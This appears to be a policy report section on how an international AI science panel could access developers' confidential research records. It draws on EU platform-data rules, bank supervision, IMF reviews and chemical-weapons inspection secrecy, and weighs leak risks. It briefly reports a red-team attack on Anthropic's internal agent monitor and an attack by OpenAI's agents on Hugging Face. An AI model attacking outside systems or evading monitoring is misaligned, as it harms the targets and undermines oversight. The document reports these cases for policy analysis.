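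The researcher applies through an online portal. The regulator in the EU country where the platform is established, often Ireland, makes the final decision. It checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who is funding the work and can keep the data secure. The research must also help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge how well platforms are reducing them. The regulator then sends the request to the platform, so the company does not choose who studies it.

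The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if providing access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides within a further 15 days. If the platform and the regulator still disagree, the platform can ask for mediation. The regulator can require researchers to analyse sensitive data in a secure environment. The researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge.

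Platforms also have to publish an overview of the data that researchers could request. A similar rule for AI developers would help a panel a great deal. For example, a company might have to disclose that it keeps monthly experiment counts for each research team, without revealing the counts. The panel could then ask for specific records and would notice if some teams were missing from the records it received.

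The procedure's handling of trade secrets would also need to change. A platform's most sensitive data is often about its users, and researchers can work with much of it without names or other identifying details. The sensitive part of a developer's research records is usually the business information itself, so developers would raise the trade secret objection far more often. A panel would need a rule that lets vetted readers see trade secrets in a secure room and applies the objection mainly to what they publish.

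Enforcement can also be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, partly over researchers' access to public data. In December 2025, it fined the company €120 million for this and two other breaches. A panel that reported every year would have had to publish two reports in that time without the data.

### The position in the United States

As of December 2026, no federal law requires American developers to admit outside evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Charnock and colleagues cite laws that already provide for on-site inspections at American nuclear plants, banks and meat producers.

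The measures reported from the draft do not include sharing findings with foreign governments or international bodies. The evaluators probably could not do so without a specific provision, because the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose companies' secrets unless the law authorises it. Congress could add a clause letting the evaluators brief named members of the UN panel, but this seems unlikely while the US government objects to how the UN chose the panel's members.

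Illinois has gone further than the federal government. Its law SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor will mainly check whether a company has met the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, and would have little reason to measure how fast the company's research is progressing.

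The audit duty does not entitle an international panel to the auditor's findings. The developer hires the auditor, so their contract would normally determine who else may see confidential material. A developer could agree to let the panel question the auditor, but the panel would still depend on the developer's consent.

### Would compulsion work better than consent?

The main advantage of a legal duty is that a developer with embarrassing results could not quietly drop out. Suppose AI has multiplied the speed of research at four companies by 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4, an average of 1.6. If the fastest company withdraws because it fears regulation, the average falls to about 1.3, and governments would think they had more time than they do. A law would also treat companies equally, so those that cooperate would not bear costs and risks that their rivals avoid.

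A developer might do only the minimum that a law requires. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what this means in practice. A company could argue that letting evaluators query a model for a few weeks was enough. It might also have its lawyers review every answer, particularly if the regulator could use the answers to justify a fine. But voluntary cooperation can be minimal too. The AI Office judged the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

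A law could reduce this problem by listing the records a developer must provide. It could also bar the regulator from using a panel's interviews as evidence against the company, so researchers could speak more freely. The regulator would probably resist this rule if an interview revealed a serious danger, so the law would need an exception for such cases.

Lawsuits could delay access even under a well-written law. A developer might dispute whether a record is necessary, whether it concerns exempt research, or whether the experts can keep it safe. Fixed deadlines like those in the Digital Services Act would help, especially if the developer had to provide undisputed records while the dispute continued.

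The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers sometimes warn that strict rules will make them move elsewhere, but to escape the Act a company would have to give up European customers or offer them only older models. A small country would not have the same leverage, because many developers could do without its customers. A law requiring developers to admit a panel is therefore most likely to work in a large market or in a country where developers do their research.

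A refusal by a major government would be harder to overcome. If the EU demanded research records from an American developer, the US government could forbid the company to send them, perhaps through export controls, as it did with two Anthropic models in June. The company would then have to break either EU or US law. The EU could fine it for withholding the records, but the UN panel still would not have them.

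For now, the most practical legal route is probably for the EU panel to ask the AI Office for the same few figures from every large developer and publish a range that reveals no trade secrets. The UN panel could use that range and state which companies had refused to answer and on what grounds. This would not require a treaty or American consent in advance, though the AI Office would first have to show that its powers cover research inside the companies.

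## Do financial regulators offer a model for sharing confidential data?

A regulator that has obtained a developer's records still needs a lawful way to share them with an international body. Bank supervisors have worked on this problem for decades, because large banks operate in many countries and each government sees only part of their business. Supervisors now pool confidential data on about 30 banks at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation in Basel owned by central banks. International bodies receive only aggregated figures, and the public receives no data.

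### How supervisors exchange secrets

Bank supervisors have a legal duty of secrecy. In the EU, they may generally disclose what they learn about a bank only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify the bank. The main exceptions are criminal cases and exchanges with other authorities that have similar duties. In the United States, banks must keep this information secret too, and generally may not publish their own examination ratings. A panel might want a similar rule for developers, because a developer could otherwise quote the flattering parts of a confidential review and omit the rest.

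To exchange information across borders, two supervisors usually sign a memorandum of understanding that lists what they will share, for what purpose and who may read it. EU supervisors may sign one only if the other country's secrecy rules are equivalent to their own, and they need the original supplier's consent before passing on information from another EU country. Most of these memoranda are not legally binding. They work largely because a supervisor that leaked information would stop receiving information about foreign banks that matter to its own economy.

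The supervisors of a bank that operates in many countries form a group called a college. HSBC, for example, is based in London and earns much of its profit in Asia, so the British supervisor chairs a college that includes Asian supervisors. The home supervisor often shares more information with a small core group than with the full college. The supervisor in a country where the bank has only a minor branch may therefore learn little, even if that branch is very important locally.

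Supervisors also collect evidence on site. The European Central Bank's 2018 guide to inspections divides a visit into preparation, investigation and reporting. The inspection team works independently of the bank's day-to-day supervisors but coordinates with them. Inspectors interview staff, follow individual transactions through the bank's systems and check samples of files. They discuss a draft report with the bank at an exit meeting, and the bank can comment in writing before they finish the report, which stays confidential. The European Central Bank can also arrive unannounced and order the bank to fix what the team finds, but a science panel could not do either.

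On-site examinations seem to make supervisors' ratings more informative. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a research conference, summarises evidence for this, along with evidence that the ratings reflect examiners' non-public insight as well as public data.

### The International Data Hub

During the 2008 financial crisis, each supervisor knew what its own banks stood to lose if Lehman Brothers or the insurer AIG failed, but nobody knew the total. *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (2023), by Michael Hsu, then the acting head of an American bank regulator, describes how supervisors responded. They built on a simple table that a few American officials had made in the mid-2000s, with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer that had sold it protection against losses. Every bank thought its own position was safe,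 but the totals were "eye-opening". A group of supervisors used the same layout to combine the largest exposures of banks in several countries, and the BIS took over the work when the International Data Hub opened in 2013.

Banks report two kinds of data for the hub. One covers their dealings with named institutions, such as how much Bank X has lent to Bank Y and who provides most of Bank X's funding. The other covers exposure to whole countries and sectors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data*, the eight American banks that count as globally important must file the second kind every quarter, breaking down their assets and liabilities by financial instrument, currency, maturity, country and sector. The Federal Reserve then sends the data to the hub.

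By 2023, according to Hsu, the hub was receiving data from 11 jurisdictions on 25 globally important banks and five that were important mainly in their home countries. The table shows who can see the results, based on the BIS's description of the hub.

| Recipient | What they receive | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Home supervisors of the reporting banks | Confidential reports on the banks and the links between them | Only designated staff may read them |
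| Selected international financial institutions | Occasional special reports with aggregated figures | All the home supervisors must approve |
| Other governments, researchers and the public | Nothing | None |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, promoted the project but could not see its results at first. At the launch, only the participating national supervisors were to receive reports (FSB, 2013). Slides from the IMF (2015) show a plan to extend access first to the authorities that monitor the whole financial system and then to international institutions. More than four years after the launch, supervisors were still working out the practical details of what the IMF, the FSB and the BIS itself would receive, according to *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro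 linkages and network effects* (Tissot and Bese Goksu, 2017).

The hub's analysts work at the BIS and handle data on individual banks, while the rest of the organisation receives only aggregates. The UN could similarly host a small unit that held developers' data without letting panel members or other UN officials read it.

Tissot and Bese Goksu describe the hub as the first arrangement for regularly sharing supervisors' data on individual banks across countries. Before joining, the authorities assessed one another's confidentiality rules. They then signed a multilateral memorandum, and a group of senior supervisors now oversees the data and access to it. A UN panel might struggle to pass such an assessment as long as the General Assembly can authorise the panel's members to disclose what they learn.

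The reporting itself is fairly cheap. The Federal Reserve estimates that each quarterly report takes 579 hours, which comes to about $167,000 a year per bank. Building the systems was harder. In 2015 the IIF, a global association of financial firms, called compliance with the hub's templates "still a massive task".

The data hub also took a long time to set up. The G20, a group of major economies, asked for better data in November 2009. In *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011), the FSB planned to have all three phases running by the end of 2014. The first data arrived in March 2013, but the detailed balance-sheet data from American banks did not reach the hub until early 2020. A panel that waited that long for a similar system would publish about ten annual reports without it.

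A panel can also learn little from the hub about publishing findings, because the hub's reports stay with supervisors. A better example is the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. It tests proposed rules on confidential data from about 250 banks and regularly publishes aggregated results, according to Tissot and Bese Goksu. But it is much easier to hide one contributor's data among that many banks than among five developers.

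### How the IMF turns confidential data into a public report

The IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program is closer to what a science panel needs, because it usually ends in a published report. The IMF and the World Bank started it in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. IMF staff examine, for example, how well a country's banks would survive a severe recession and how well its supervisors do their jobs. The program's stability assessment is mandatory every five or ten years for 47 economies with important financial sectors.

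Even in a mandatory assessment, the IMF has no right to see an individual bank's data. Under its founding treaty, members need not provide information detailed enough to disclose the affairs of individuals or companies. Access therefore depends on each government. Some let IMF staff analyse data on individual banks at the supervisor's offices, and some remove the banks' names first. Others run the stress test themselves and give the staff the results.

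The published report might say that banks holding 15% of the system's assets would fall below the minimum capital requirement, without naming them. The government can also ask the IMF to delete highly market-sensitive passages before publication. A passage qualifies only if it contains information that is not already public and is specific enough to disrupt markets in the near future. If the deletions would undermine the overall assessment, the IMF can decide not to publish the report.

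A panel could adapt this test to developers' secrets. A company that wanted a figure removed would have to explain how a rival could use it and for how long. The panel should be more reluctant than the IMF to withhold a whole report, because a company might otherwise block publication by asking for heavy deletions. The panel could instead publish the sections that did not depend on the disputed material.

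The IMF also shows that an organisation with nearly every country as a member can handle sensitive national data. It does this partly by keeping the most sensitive details out of the report to its board, where directors represent all the members. But IMF staff deal with governments that already have legal access to the banks. Most governments could not offer a panel the same access to AI developers, because they don't have it themselves.

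### Proposals to supervise AI developers like banks

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, summarises the fullest argument for applying bank supervision to AI. Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Parliament or Congress would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Developers would then file regular reports. Supervisors could ask for more information, attend internal meetings and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

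Wills expects supervisors to learn about advances that a company has not announced, and about how its staff use AI tools. A panel would need similar information to measure how much AI is speeding up research. But he is writing about national governments, so a panel would depend on their supervisors to share what they found. In the underlying paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), he argues that governments should use supervision only when no other kind of regulation would work, because it gives officials so much discretion. He also warns that supervisors may defer too much to companies that can offer them much higher salaries, and that hackers may target supervisors to get the companies' secrets.

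Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made a similar case in The Wall Street Journal in May, calling bank supervision the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI developers. They preferred it to product-safety laws or an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog that objected to putting another body of experts in charge. Charnock and colleagues cite both Wills and the professors' longer paper, *Supervising Risk*, as arguments for learning from industries with on-site reviews, but note that none of this earlier work explains what such reviews should involve at an AI developer.

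A rival proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers with money from the industry, under federal supervision. Thomas (2026) proposed an equivalent for AI in April. Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in July. Such a body could help a panel by defining common measures and collecting them from every member. But its members would pay for it, so the panel would need to know who had chosen the measures and whether anyone outside the industry had checked the figures.

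### What financial authorities did about advanced models in 2026

Financial officials took an interest in advanced AI in 2026, mainly as a threat to banks. On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic had withheld the model from public release because of its ability to find software flaws. The officials must have learned about the model from Anthropic or from others with access, but the reported meeting was not itself an example of a developer briefing supervisors.

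Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that American regulators were considering supervisory approaches to Anthropic's Mythos and guidance for banks on the risks of relying on outside suppliers (Roland 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says*). In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers about the danger advanced models posed to the financial system. PYMNTS interpreted the letter as a call for authorities to ensure that developers have adequate testing and security before they release highly capable systems (*FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*).

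None of these accounts describes a financial supervisor obtaining a developer's confidential records. Supervisors' powers mostly cover banks. But an EU law lets financial supervisors inspect technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the sector, and a developer could become one if enough banks relied on its models. The supervisors would want to know whether the service was secure and reliable, so they would have little reason to ask how fast the developer's own research was moving.

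### Where the comparison fails

A bank depends on the state in ways that an AI developer does not. It needs a licence to take deposits, the government insures many of those deposits, and the central bank may lend to it in a crisis. Conti-Brown and a co-author wrote earlier that supervisors represent a government that has "essentially guaranteed the resilience of the financial system". A bank that hides its records risks losing this support. Wills's licence would give a national supervisor, but not the UN panel, similar leverage over developers.

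A panel that copied the data hub's membership rules would also exclude most of the countries it was set up to inform. Each authority in the hub supplies figures on its own banks and in return sees figures on everyone else's. Most UN member states have no leading AI developer, so they would have no data to contribute and would see nothing under those rules, although they are the governments that most need a panel.

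Each country's participation also matters more in AI because there are so few companies. The banking hub is still useful even though some globally important banks are based in countries that have not joined. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so an AI hub that lacked either country would miss much of the most important research. If every authority had to approve a report, either government could block it.

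Banks already had established accounting standards, although these differed between countries, and agreeing on the hub's templates still took years. AI developers have no agreed definition of an experiment. One company might count 1,000 ten-minute tests in a month while another counts 20 training runs that each last a week. Adding these together would not show governments how fast research is moving. Anthropic published a paper in 2026 on measuring the pace of AI development inside companies, but other developers have not agreed to use its measures. Brundage and colleagues describe outside access to developers as a set of individually negotiated contracts, and standards as still at an early stage.

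*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) identifies another difference. A supervisor could once read the short list of factors a bank used to score borrowers and trace each one to the bank's documents. An AI model changes often and has no such list. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe, but it matters less for measuring the pace of research, because staff numbers and computing budgets are ordinary business records, much like a bank's accounts.

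Access to records does not guarantee that supervisors will understand them or act in time. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) revisits the spring of 2023, when three of the four largest bank failures in American history took place within weeks. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, one of the three, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. A science panel would not be responsible for making AI developers fix problems, but it could underestimate those problems just as easily, and it would have far fewer staff.

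### What a panel could copy

The FSB began by listing ten questions to answer with its data, such as whether large banks were all increasing their lending against commercial property in the same places. A panel could also start with questions, such as whether research is speeding up at several developers at once and whether extra computing power explains the change. It would then request only the figures needed to answer them, making it harder for a company to object that the request was too broad.

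The list could be short. The supervisors' joint project in 2008 began with each bank's 20 largest exposures to each of three types of counterparty, and added more detailed reports years later. For AI, each developer might report four figures a year: the number of research staff, the computing power they used, the number of training runs above an agreed size, and the time it took to match the previous year's best model with the same computing power. These figures would be comparable across companies, though they would not show how much of the change was due to AI. A standing technical group would have to maintain the definitions, because otherwise a company could improve its figures by changing what it counted.

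A panel would also need a rule for deciding which companies must report. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* describes how regulators score banks on a set of indicators and select those above a cut-off, with some room for judgement. Computing power would be an obvious indicator for AI developers. Room for judgement would be useful too, since a company might stay just below a fixed threshold or train strong models with less computing power.

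Developers could first send the figures to an authority they already deal with, such as a national safety institute or the EU's AI Office. A small technical unit, bound by secrecy rules like those that supervisors accept from one another, would combine the figures and send the panel a range. The authorities should agree what the panel will receive before they collect any data, to avoid the hub's long delays over access for international institutions. They should also let each authority withhold only its own companies' figures, so that one refusal would not block the whole report. The panel could then publish a range for the remaining companies and name the countries whose data were missing.

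The panel would also need to be able to question the figures. Hsu said the hub's main value lay less in its reports than in asking and answering questions together. If the range suddenly widened, the panel could ask the unit whether one company had pulled ahead or changed its definitions. The unit might not be able to name the company, but it could go back to the national authority for an explanation.

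## What could leak, and how much would it matter?

A technical unit that combined developers' figures would hold information that rivals and foreign governments might want. Panel members who visited a company would also remember some of what they read. The harm from a leak would depend mostly on what leaked. One company's experiment counts might interest its competitors for a few months, while a thief with a copy of its best model could run it for as long as it stayed useful.

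### What a thief could do with each kind of material

The table ranks six kinds of material by how much harm a leak would usually do, starting with the most harmful. The last column shows that a panel could often answer its question with something much less sensitive.

| Material | What a leak could allow | A question it bears on | What the panel would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with enough hardware could run the model without safeguards | Is a model hiding dangerous abilities? | A report by evaluators who tested it on the developer's machines |
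| Training methods | A rival or a state could build better models of its own | How soon could others match the newest models? | An estimate of how much computing power recent methods save |
| Security details | A thief could plan a way to the weights | How well do developers protect their models? | The level of protection that an assessor confirmed |
| Dangerous test results | Someone could follow instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack | Do new models help people cause serious harm? | Scores and an expert's judgement, without the transcripts |
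| Usage data | Users could lose their privacy | Who uses AI, and for what? | Anonymised totals |
| Summary statistics | Rivals could estimate a company's plans | How much is AI speeding up AI research? | The figures themselves, or a range |

In its study of how to protect AI models, the American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out their weights. The weights combine the results of a developer's spending on data, computing power and research. But they are very large files, so a company has a reasonable chance of noticing or preventing an attempt to copy them.

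Training methods are smaller and harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that some methods may be worth more than any single model, because a thief can use them to improve one model after another. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

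Whether weights or training methods belong at the top of the table depends on who steals them. A criminal group could do more with weights, since it lacks the computing power and staff to train a leading model, but a government with large data centres might prefer the methods. The order of the other rows is also approximate, because a single workable pathogen protocol could do more harm than most training methods.

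A panel has little reason to hold anything from the top four rows. Much of what governments want to know about jobs, education, health care, the spread of AI and the pace of research involves usage data and statistics. Even a panel assessing developers' security could report that a company had met a certain standard without receiving a list of its weaknesses.

RAND's five security levels could provide that standard. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 4 covers most ordinary operations by leading state agencies. Level 5 is meant to withstand those agencies' top-priority operations, which RAND imagines as up to 1,000 people spending as much as $1 billion over several years.

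### How material could get out

An intelligence agency might try to recruit or pressure a panel member. The UN panel includes two members from the United States, two from China and one from the Russian Federation (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). There is no reason to think any of them disloyal to the panel, but governments can compel cooperation. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, obliges citizens to assist intelligence work, and American law lets the government compel US communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. A member from any country could also face threats to their family or career. Vetting might not help, because the pressure could begin after the member had joined.

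Hackers could steal developers' records without a panel member's help. In 2019, hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna. The public found out only in January 2020, when the news organisation The New Humanitarian reported it. A panel that kept developers' records on ordinary UN systems, or let members read them on their own laptops, would ask companies to trust security they could not inspect.

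Honest people can also carry know-how to a rival without noticing. In their paper on access to models, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could do this, though they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely overall. A professor who had seen one developer abandon a line of research might later steer a student away from it, and that student might work for a competitor. Some of the most valuable training methods can be described in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who consistently treated human sources as the most serious threat to the secrecy of training methods. These sources include employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation or at a conference.

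The panel could also publish a secret by mistake. In 2023, during a US court case over Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, somebody blacked out figures in a Sony document with a pen, but readers could still make out the budgets of two games in the scanned copy. A panel could make a similar error by publishing a spreadsheet with hidden columns or a chart showing each company as an unlabelled dot. A reviewer who knew the secrets but had not written the report would have a good chance of catching such errors.

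### Spying on earlier inspectors

Intelligence services have used or attacked international inspectorates before. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, and depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. In January 1999, unnamed American officials told The New York Times that US spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that American agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's monitoring system and listened to the Iraqi military without telling the commission. The US government acknowledged supporting UNSCOM with intelligence, but much of the detail still comes from unnamed officials and former inspectors, who disagree about how much the commission's leaders knew.

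Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and these reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN disarmament inspections did not resume until November 2002. The spying was only one of several reasons for the gap. The commission's successor employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

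The country accused of misusing UNSCOM was one of its main supporters, so excluding people from hostile states would not have solved the problem. An AI panel should therefore be wary of any government that offers it free staff or equipment.

The second case involved the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Netherlands expelled them and made the case public in October, when the United States also charged them. Russia denied that they had been spying.

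The OPCW had recently analysed samples from a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, for which Britain blamed Russia. The officers may therefore have been more interested in the OPCW's own work than in any chemical company's secrets. A government could likewise target an AI panel's unpublished draft if it expected the draft to criticise its own country's developers. The panel would therefore need to protect its drafts even if no company ever gave it a confidential document.

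### How the chemical weapons inspectorate protects secrets

The convention limits what inspectors see and what they may do with it afterwards. An approach called managed access limits what they see. During a challenge inspection, which one country can request if it suspects another of cheating, the inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in some other way.

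A developer could use managed access to hide the names of unreleased projects while showing a panel how much computing power each one used. If it refused to open a project's file, it could instead let the experts interview the project's manager or compare the total computing power with an electricity bill. But there is little practical experience with challenge inspections, where the strictest version of these rules applies, because no country requested one in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years.

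The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets rules for handling confidential information. Inspectors may request only what they need for their task, and must not record unrelated things they see. They can leave photographs and plans locked up at the site. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the organisation. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before a staff member is cleared to see confidential information about it. A supplement by the OPCW (2008) explains that more sensitive documents get more protection.

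If a member country alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general must promptly investigate, and can waive a staff member's immunity in serious cases. However, the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. A developer would probably dislike that rule, since it would have to recover its losses from an individual who could not pay them.

The annex would need some changes for an AI panel. It gives rights to countries, so a chemical company that wants protection has to ask its government for help. A panel would have to give developers some of these rights directly, such as notice of who will read their records. It would also need terms that vary with the material, instead of the annex's single five-year term.

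These rules would not have stopped the 2018 operation, which targeted the OPCW from outside. They might have reduced the damage if it had succeeded, because any plans the inspectors had left locked up at a factory would not have been on the OPCW's network.

### Six readers or forty

If each reader again has a 1% chance of causing a leak in a year, the chance of a leak is about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶) for five panel members and one technical officer, compared with about 33% for 40 readers. Over a panel member's three-year term, the figures rise to about 17% and 70%. The 1% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real figure.

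The calculation assumes that the readers' risks are independent, which may be wrong. If all the readers use the same server, one break-in could expose everyone's files. A server with a 2% chance of a breach each year would raise the total risk for six readers to about 8%, and reducing the number of readers could never bring it below 2%.

Attackers would also choose their targets, and each of six people known to have access might attract far more attention than each of 40 would. If that attention raised each person's risk from 1% to about 6.5%, the group of six would be no safer than the whole panel of 40 at 1% each. This is a reason to be careful about publishing readers' names before a review is over, even though governments and critics would want to know who they are.

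The harm from a leak also depends on what is leaked, not on how likely the leak is. A 6% chance of leaking a leading model's weights would be unacceptable, while a 33% chance of leaking a range the panel planned to publish next month would hardly matter. The panel would therefore gain more by declining the most dangerous material than by reducing the number of readers.

### When a government controls the secret

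A developer might be willing to accept the remaining risk, but its government might not. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they do not plan to publish their methods.

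*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also asked developers to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. VandeHei also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

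The NSA briefed a close ally, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer then publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The UN panel is not known to have received a briefing.

Both companies appear to have wanted secrecy too, so these events do not prove that a government has stopped a willing company from informing a panel. A closer case came in September, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US had tested them, because both companies had worked with the institute voluntarily. Together, the two cases suggest that a panel should ask early whether a developer's government has to approve what the developer shares.

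Secrecy also caused problems. On 2 December, the NSA called for an immediate move to newer encryption, and eight large technology companies supported it. American agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and that the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

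An independent panel might have been useful that week. Governments mainly needed to know which systems to replace and how quickly, and a panel could have advised them on this without learning how the attacks worked. It would still have had to word its advice carefully, because if it named the weakest systems, attackers would also learn which ones to target.

### How much risk a panel would add

Developers already let many researchers, contractors, lawyers and cloud company staff see confidential material, so a few panel members might add little to the risk of a leak. If 500 employees can see a company's experiment counts, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Adding six panel members with a 1% chance each would raise it to about 43%.

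This argument is weaker for secrets that few people know. If only 20 executives can read a document, giving the same six outsiders access would raise the chance of a leak from 2% to nearly 8%. A developer could fairly refuse to show its plans for the next model while allowing access to records that hundreds of employees use every day.

The added risk also depends on the developer's own security. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were between RAND's levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on level 4. This was one person's guess, and companies do not publish such information. If the estimate is still roughly right, a leading intelligence agency could probably steal what it wanted directly from a developer and would have little need for the panel. But as developers improve their defences, a panel with weaker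 defences would become the easier target.

A panel could not realistically match the strongest protection. For training methods at level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. Few unpaid professors would accept these conditions. Level 5 would also stop anyone from working on more than one of the most sensitive projects, but a panel member studying the whole industry would need to compare several companies.

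If the panel stored several developers' secrets together to compare them, a thief might be able to steal them all in one break-in, whereas today the thief would have to break into each company. The panel could avoid creating this risk by leaving the detailed records with each developer and taking only the few figures it needs to compare. Anyone who broke into the panel's systems would then find little beyond what it already planned to publish.

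## Why would developers agree or refuse to share?

Letting a panel take away only a few figures would lower the risk of a leak, but a developer would still need a reason to open its records. No developer is known to have said whether it would admit a science panel, so any forecast must be inferred from how developers treat outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators work inside their companies in 2026, and the terms of those visits are the best evidence of what developers want from such access and what they fear.

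### What a developer could gain

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the fullest explanation from a company. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but says it cannot publish all the material behind them because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their own conclusions. An outsider who has seen a company's records may also be more able than the company to convince sceptical customers that its safeguards work.

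Outsiders also find faults. When a METR employee attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents in March, the exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. A panel would offer less of this benefit, since its members would mostly read records.

A developer may also want to know what its rivals are doing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to limit how fast companies develop more capable AI. A company that slowed down would want evidence that its competitors had too, and a panel could help by applying the same definitions at each company.

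Taking part gives a company some influence over the assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about the pace of their progress. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices, including letting them withdraw without public notice. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

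Voluntary access might also help a company avoid stricter laws. This motive is an inference, but it fits the timing of the promises by Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which came after an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face alarmed the public. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little authority to check Anthropic, and that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. But Anthropic also set itself a 15 December deadline to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It would have little reason to do that if it wanted to keep governments out altogether, although it might well want to shape the rules.

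### What a developer could lose

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest any outsider has come to answering governments' question about the pace of research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said these redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A science panel that asked about the pace of research should expect developers to raise this objection too.

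Developers also have to trust an evaluator's security. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for paid access to public models. In May, someone probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

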